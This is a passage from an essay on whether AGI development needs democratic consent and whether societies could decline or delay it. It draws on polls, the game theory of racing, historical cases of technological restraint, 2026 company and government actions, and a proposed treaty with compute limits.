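In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands a treatment's risks can refuse it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that this idea doesn't suit projects that affect many people. If everyone has a veto, hardly any project can go ahead. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so it is misleading to speak of informed consent.

Häggström accepts this and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He says that would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue that voters understood. He later proposed in *Full speed ahead!* that the minimum should be the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he admits might be too much.

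However, a majority vote can settle a disagreement without the losers' consent. If 60% of the world's people voted to launch AGI, nearly 3.3 billion others would face the risk without having agreed to it. About three in ten people are under 18 and would presumably have no vote, though they have the most years to lose. Many constitutions stop majorities from voting away a minority's basic rights, and no right seems more basic than the right not to be killed.

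A vote against AGI would also bind a minority. At current rates, about 600 million people, roughly 7% of humanity, will die in the next ten years. If everyone else preferred to wait, these people would be outvoted and might lose their only chance of a cure.

Still, wrongly voting to launch is worse than wrongly voting to wait. If a majority wrongly votes to wait, those still alive can vote again, but a mistaken launch may kill everyone. That is a good reason to require at least a majority, and perhaps a much larger one, before a launch.

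### Risks that people impose every day

A society that required consent for every risk would have to ban ordinary activities such as driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of harming someone must be before imposing it no longer violates that person's rights. He considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensated anyone they harmed. But people would then live in fear of harms that money can't make up for, and no payment could compensate someone who was killed.

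Nozick also thought that a society that forbids a risky activity should compensate the people the ban disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive. By the same reasoning, a society that held back AGI for everyone's safety might owe something to people with illnesses that AGI could have cured. The obvious compensation would be more funding for ordinary medical research.

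Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Roads roughly meet this standard, because a pedestrian who faces danger from cars may also drive one and may someday need an ambulance.

AGI meets this standard poorly. A few thousand people would impose the risk on eight billion, who couldn't impose a comparable risk in return. After a car crash, the survivors can demand seat belts or lower speed limits, but nobody could improve the rules after extinction. The benefits may also be shared very unequally. A farmer in Kenya would face the same chance of extinction as a shareholder in California, with a much smaller chance of early access to a new cure. Companies and governments could fix this inequality by guaranteeing everyone a share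 of the benefits before AGI is launched, but that wouldn't make the danger any smaller or easier to reverse.

Supporters of AGI can reply that nobody consented to dying of cancer either. But people need consent for what they do to one another, and cancer isn't something anyone does to a patient. Banning AGI would be something people do to her, though, so she could fairly complain that they were blocking her rescue.

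Her complaint is serious, but it has limits. Since 2018, US federal law has let some dying patients take drugs that regulators haven't approved, but these patients risk only their own lives. Few people think a patient would also have the right to take a drug that might kill all her neighbours, even if it were her last hope.

### Would people agree if they understood?

Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without her consent because she would presumably agree and they can't ask her. People can be asked about AGI, so this reasoning doesn't extend to them, even if well-informed people would agree to AGI that gave them a better chance of a long life. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. At best, it gives a reason to think that the terms are fair.

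The answer also depends on whom we imagine giving consent. The economist John Harsanyi imagined people choosing rules for society without knowing who they would be in it, and concluded that they would maximise average well-being. Such people might accept a large risk of extinction for the chance of living 1,400 years. John Rawls thought people in a similar position would protect themselves against the worst outcome, so they would probably refuse. Appealing to hypothetical consent therefore leaves the disagreement about how cautious to be unresolved.

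A supporter of early launch could say that people who refuse are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, only to a kind that offers people much longer lives at a high risk of killing everyone. In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom has said that the patient in his surgery example would presumably still make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever ought to decide. On that reading, his models can inform voters but can't replace their votes.

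### What people say they want

Most of the polls that ask directly about superintelligence come from groups that want restrictions on it. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports one, a YouGov survey of British adults, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports another. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives a fuller breakdown of the institute's main result, and discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher.

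Two polls from 2026 asked likely voters in the United States about particular AI policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used an opt-in online panel to ask about several ways of regulating AI. Data for Progress asked about a bill in Congress, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

| Poll | Sample | Question or proposal | Result | Reported by |
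|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support | ControlAI |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | Transformer |
| Same poll | Same | When should anyone develop "expert-level" AI? | 17% never, 40% not until it is shown to be safe and controllable | Future of Life Institute |
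| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Hold off on smarter-than-human AI until its developers show that they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree | AI Policy Institute |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 US likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |

In the autumn 2025 poll, only 5% wanted developers to build either kind of AI as quickly as possible. News organisations have asked simpler questions about speed and got similar results. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in September 2026, 55% of 1,277 American adults told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*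 (2026), 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe over no regulation, which 17% chose. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Yet 82% of the same sample agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, which is close to the ban that only 21% chose over safety standards.

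The respondents may have seen no conflict, because the mandatory standards included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. If nobody yet knows how to make such guardrails for superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues believe, most respondents chose something that companies can't currently provide. People might answer differently if they were told this.

The 68% who supported the bill in Congress may include people who wanted only its temporary pause and not its permanent ban. The year before, only 30% had said that superhuman AI should never be developed. Opinion may have hardened since, but in the same month as the Data for Progress poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

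These polls are good evidence that most Americans and Britons don't want companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. They are much weaker evidence that people want to give it up forever, and they don't measure how much risk people would accept in return for, say, a cure for dementia.

The surveys also don't support claims about humanity. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre's complaint that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". Aguirre added that his institute had asked, but it surveyed 2,000 people in one country with about 4% of the world's population.

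There is less evidence from elsewhere. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration, according to GZERO Media (2026). That shows people are worried, but not what they want done. Many people know little about the subject. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Futurism, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Even in the United States, 44% of people in an earlier Public First poll didn't know that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence.

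People's opinions of everyday AI don't show whether they would accept the development of superintelligence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos surveys showing that the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025, by 12 percentage points in Germany, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. A British voter could easily like her translation app and still want to prohibit superintelligence.

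Until recently, few people acted much on their worries about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. By September 2026, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But in the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Voters in an election about AI might therefore choose on the basis of jobs and data centres, rather than make the informed decision about catastrophe that Häggström wants.

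Bostrom expects old people to prefer an earlier launch, but polls conflict on whether they worry less about AI than young people do. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The Los Angeles Times reports a poll in which people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Neither poll included a question about launch dates.

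### Who could decide?

Few people want AI companies to decide alone. Americans preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24% in the AI Policy Institute's poll. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first and national government agencies a very close second. Scientists can say how dangerous a system is, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to accept the danger for others. The main alternatives are these:

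| Who decides | What they could legitimately authorise | Whom they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Risks to investors, staff and customers who agree to them | Everyone else |
| A national legislature | Risks that fall mainly on its own citizens | Foreigners |
| A national referendum | The same, with a clearer mandate | Foreigners and children |
| A citizens' assembly | Nothing alone, but it can advise those who decide | Nearly everyone, though its members can be typical of them |
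| An international body | Perhaps risks to everyone, if its members truly represent their people | People whose governments don't speak for them |

The companies' history counts against letting any of them decide. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, that OpenAI began partly because its founders distrusted DeepMind, and that distrust of OpenAI then led others to start Anthropic and xAI. If these founders didn't trust one another with the decision, the public has little reason to trust any of them with it. However, a company can stop without anyone's permission.

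Legislatures can hold hearings and make binding rules. But voters choose a representative for many reasons, so an election victory rarely shows clear approval of a particular risk. The US Congress could permit an ordinary power station because most of the danger would fall on Americans, but about 96% of the people whom AGI might kill have no vote in American elections.

A referendum can put the question to voters separately from other issues. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The opponents won by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million, and the reactor never ran. So voters can refuse a technology even after someone has paid for it. But people across the border in Czechoslovakia had no vote, although an accident could have affected them too.

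Citizens' assemblies are better at making sure that people understand the question. Starting in 2016, 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens heard evidence on abortion and other subjects. They recommended changing the law on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. A world assembly could work similarly. If it had 100 members, chosen in proportion to population, about 35 would come from India and China and four from the United States. It would be far cheaper than a world referendum, and people from countries without leading AI companies would hold most of the seats. However, governments could ignore its advice, and its members couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else.

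The United Nations comes closest to including everyone, but it doesn't count people equally. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, can each veto a Security Council resolution, so either could block everyone else's objections. Many members also have governments that their citizens can't vote out, so even a unanimous decision might fall short of Häggström's majority.

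So no existing institution has a convincing right to authorise a launch that might kill everyone. A legislature has a much better claim to forbid one on its own territory, because protecting people from one another is a normal part of its job. If it did, it would still owe the sick a serious effort to find cures in other ways.

Countries without AI companies have the weakest position, since they face the danger but can't prevent it by declining to build AGI themselves. On Hansson's view, they would have a claim to a share of the benefits and a say in the decision. Richer countries might offer them medicines developed with AGI in return for their agreement. But if a government agreed because its people were dying of diseases that richer countries could already treat, its consent would hardly be free.

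## Could societies decline or delay AGI if they wanted to?

A country that bans AGI can't stop companies elsewhere from building it. Many people conclude that AGI is inevitable. They argue that many companies and governments will want something so valuable, that many of them will be able to build it, and that nobody can stop them all. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether anyone should build it.

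### What "inevitable" can mean

Societies may be able to prevent AGI even though several companies are already trying to build it. Most people who try to counterfeit banknotes fail because governments control the special paper and inks. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a town, which are much harder to hide than a printing press.

How long a halt could delay AGI also depends on who stops and whether the halt is enforced. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A worldwide agreement might last for decades. It is plausible that no country can prevent AGI alone, or that nobody can prevent it for ever, but neither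 claim is much of an objection to a long delay that the leading countries agree on and enforce.

Some people argue that if AGI is coming anyway, they should build it first. Elon Musk has suggested that he joined the race because AGI would be built even without him. Even if AGI is coming anyway, this argument works only if his AGI would be safer than a rival's, he can win, and his joining doesn't make everyone else hurry.

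Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the first of these assumptions. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, rather than on chance. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence to do this, which encourages others to race too. He is right about this drawback, because each company that joins on the grounds that AGI is coming anyway strengthens that argument for the next one.

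### When would rivals hold back?

Imagine two countries, A and B, that can each race to build AGI or hold back. Take the values from the earlier example, in which good AGI was worth 100 to its builder, ruin −300 and declining 0, and suppose that a country loses 60 if it has to live with a rival's AGI. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Let p be the chance that AGI ends in ruin, whoever builds it. Each country can then expect

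- 100 − 400p if it races alone, as before
- −60(1 − p) − 300p = −60 − 240p if it holds back while the other races
- 20(1 − p) − 300p = 20 − 320p if both race.

If the chance of ruin is 10%, the payoffs (A's first, then B's) are as follows:

| Ruin 10% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −84, 60 |
| A races | 60, −84 | −12, −12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A is better off racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −12, although both could have had 0.

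If the chance of ruin is 30%, the game changes:

| Ruin 30% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −132, −20 |
| A races | −20, −132 | −76, −76 |

Now neither country wants to race if the other holds back, because even the winner expects to lose 20. Mutual restraint is stable without any punishment. But a mutual race is stable too, since a country that expects its rival to race would rather race and lose 76 than hold back and lose 132. Each country will hold back only if it is at least 74% sure that the other will.

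With these payoffs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between about 6% and 25%. Below 6%, both countries gain on average from racing. Above 25%, both prefer restraint if they can trust each other. Racing could also make AGI more dangerous because both sides would hurry. If a second racer raised the risk from 30% to more than 47.5%, a country would do better to stay out even if its rival was racing.

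An agreement can also hold in a prisoner's dilemma if inspectors catch enough cheats. At a risk of 10%, a country that cheats expects to gain 60. Suppose inspectors who catch it can stop its project and impose sanctions that leave it 50 worse off. Cheating is then not worthwhile if inspectors catch cheats more than 55% of the time.

In practice, whether governments hold back depends on how dangerous each thinks AGI is. If government A puts the risk at 5% and government B puts it at 30%, A will race however well B argues for restraint. Miotti writes that superintelligence built in any country would threaten every country. A government that agreed would have a selfish reason to hold back. Most politicians who say America must beat China seem to assume that the winner would be safe.

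### Technologies that people gave up or postponed

The history of cloning and gene editing gives some support to both sides. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. A related norm against editing babies' genes failed that year, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done so in twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison. But breaking the norm gave him no power over anyone else, whereas a single group or person who built AGI despite a ban might gain a great deal of power.

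In the 1960s, American supporters of a supersonic airliner warned that foreign rivals would take the market. Congress stopped funding Boeing's design in 1971, while Britain and France went ahead with Concorde. It was noisy and expensive to run, and only two airlines bought it. Britain and France gained little from going first except prestige.

Biologists once postponed a technology and then went ahead with it. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, because they feared the experiments could create dangerous new germs. The moratorium held until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in February 1975. Governments later relaxed the rules as researchers learned that most of the experiments were safer than feared.

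The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst precedent for an agreement to forgo AGI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, and a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine factory. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

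| What helps restraint | Example | Does AGI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| There is little money in it | Supersonic airliners, cloning people | No |
| Few people can do it | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Partly. Few companies can train the largest models, but more can every year |
| Somebody controls an essential input | Public research grants in biology | Yes. A few firms make the most advanced chips |
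| Others would notice | Supersonic flights are loud | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but better algorithms aren't |
| Those who do it fear the result | Biologists might have infected themselves | Some builders do |

Past successes at restraint show that people don't always build whatever they can. But nobody gave up a fortune by forgoing human cloning, while AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year and expect far more from AGI, so a norm without enforcement would probably fail. The best reason to think enforcement could work is that AI depends on chips, which governments can track much more easily than anthrax.

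### What companies did in 2026

AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, always briefly or with exceptions. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks during the summer. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI, after more trouble with its agents, had paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, suggest that the debate entered a new phase on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Their title implies that competitors who agree to slow down together may breach competition law, which is meant to stop companies from agreeing to hold back products.

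On 30 November Amodei proposed five rules for Congress to adopt. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposals, they are:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
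- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models.
- Regulators could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic has itself postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and plans to wait 14 days before using new models in research on their successors. Suppose a company produced a new model every six months and could not work on the next one during the wait. A 90-day wait would make each generation take about 50% longer, but a 14-day wait would add only about 8%. The real delay would be smaller, because older models could do some of the work.

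Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a halt or pause in AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build AI first, and he thinks developers can make it safe. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

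Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was more direct in November, when he urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, Common Dreams reported. He warned that people might lose control of AI that improves itself, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China.

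### What governments did

The US government has mostly rejected limits. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share advanced models with the government. RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026) reports that the order specifically ruled out using it to create mandatory licensing.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It concerns vocabulary, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" (text reproduced in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, including ordinary chatbots. This could make any law against superintelligence harder to discuss, since officials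 now use nearly the same word for things that nobody wants to ban. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

That same day, Trump and the heads of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the accord's commitments as internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It adds that the accord sets no standards for the auditors to apply. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that a single company could endanger the public by breaking its promises.

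Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He has also argued that strict rules would help China catch up.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has written safety rules. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Under that definition, the ban would outlaw AGI too, and a strict court might apply it to some systems already on sale.

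The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. But many Democrats may prefer milder rules, and Trump could veto the bill, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

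In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence by the danger it poses, as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can subvert or sideline the authorities. This avoids banning intelligent but harmless systems. But nobody could be sure that a system met the definition before it was built, so the bill would also let the government restrict "precursors", the resources used to build superintelligence.

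More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban. The government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A week earlier, the AI minister had told Parliament that Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The bill's next debate was due on 13 November, but it was unlikely to get much further without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

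Burnham has since become more worried. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point", and that Britain would use its year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He hopes governments will sign it in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives the compact's central principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The principle is easy to support because nobody has yet said which systems it would rule out.

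China's leaders use similar language. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a Chinese spokesman who responded to Amodei's September essay by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China so that American companies have a big enough lead to slow down safely. That might give them some extra months, but it could also make China less willing to accept limits of its own.

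After Trump and Xi met in September, Axios reported that they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology. The channel could help build the trust that mutual restraint requires, but it doesn't limit what either country may develop.

### A treaty in detail

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed plan for a worldwide halt in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which other countries could join later. The treaty would limit AI training by the total number of calculations it uses:

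| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as many calculations as the limit allows. People could keep using the AI they already had, and many scientific tools would fall outside the rules entirely. The 2020 version of AlphaFold, for example, probably needed fewer than 10²² calculations.

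Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips and monitoring their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, together they would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one. Someone could try to evade the limits by linking many small groups of chips over the internet, so inspectors would need to know where the chips had gone as well as how many were in one place.

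Counting calculations isn't enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. If the number needed for a given ability halved every year, then after five years a model trained at the upper limit would be as capable as one that needed 32 times the limit at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such work. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a small team with a good idea is far easier to hide than a data centre, as the Soviet programme suggests.

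They believe the treaty would have worked technically if governments had adopted it at once, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. With each year of delay, there are more chips in more places, which makes the treaty harder to implement.

Some philosophers have suggested waiting for AI accidents and using them to win support for a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred object that a company can describe a small accident as a technical fault that it has fixed, while a very large one may come too late. Events since the attack on Hugging Face fit their point about small accidents. Politicians introduced bills, but companies mostly promised better safeguards and carried on.

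Sterri and Skjelbred put more hope in workers. If AI destroyed many jobs quickly, labour movements in different countries might demand a ban together, and nobody could dismiss mass unemployment as a glitch. They suggest that people who want a ban should perhaps allow rapid automation, or even encourage it. The plan is risky, and they acknowledge that angry, unemployed people might turn to an authoritarian leader instead. Deliberately letting workers lose their livelihoods to win their votes would also be hard to defend if the workers found out.

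### The costs of restraint

The most obvious drawback is losing whatever good AGI would have done. Persuasion argues that governments should regulate AI as they regulated railways and aviation, with clear standards that burden developers as little as possible. But those industries became safe largely by learning from crashes, and nobody could learn from an extinction. A treaty that capped training would also mean losing many improvements unrelated to superintelligence, such as better tutors and more reliable software.

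Enforcement would require a lot of surveillance. Governments would monitor data centres and electricity use, investigate researchers and forbid some scientific papers. Most people would never notice, because they don't own 16 specialised chips, but machine-learning researchers would lose a freedom that most scientists take for granted. Inspectors might also learn commercial and military secrets from the data centres they visited, so each country would worry about spying.

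The people who enforced a ban would have unusual power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also quotes Le Pogam's warning that large companies with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Under the treaty, the United States and China would start out as the only members of the council that decided what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think that the present race creates more. That is plausible, because a government could do far more with AGI than with control over chips. Separate inspectorates, open reports and a fixed date for renewing the treaty would reduce the danger. But trusting two governments would still be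 risky, because Scher and colleagues expect that the treaty might have to last for decades.

Partial restraint can reward the least careful developers. While Anthropic was holding back, Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That doesn't show Google was reckless, but a careful company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to its competitors, and may lose influence over how they behave. This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer at once. It is a weaker argument against pausing at all, because a lead of a few months is worth little if nobody can use it safely.

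A ban that covers only the use of AI could be worse still. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that investors might keep funding research in the hope that the ban would end. Models would become more capable in private, and the temptation to use them would grow. If the ban then collapsed, companies would release several years of progress at once, and society would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. A government that wants to delay AGI therefore has to restrict training as well as release, even though training is harder to police.
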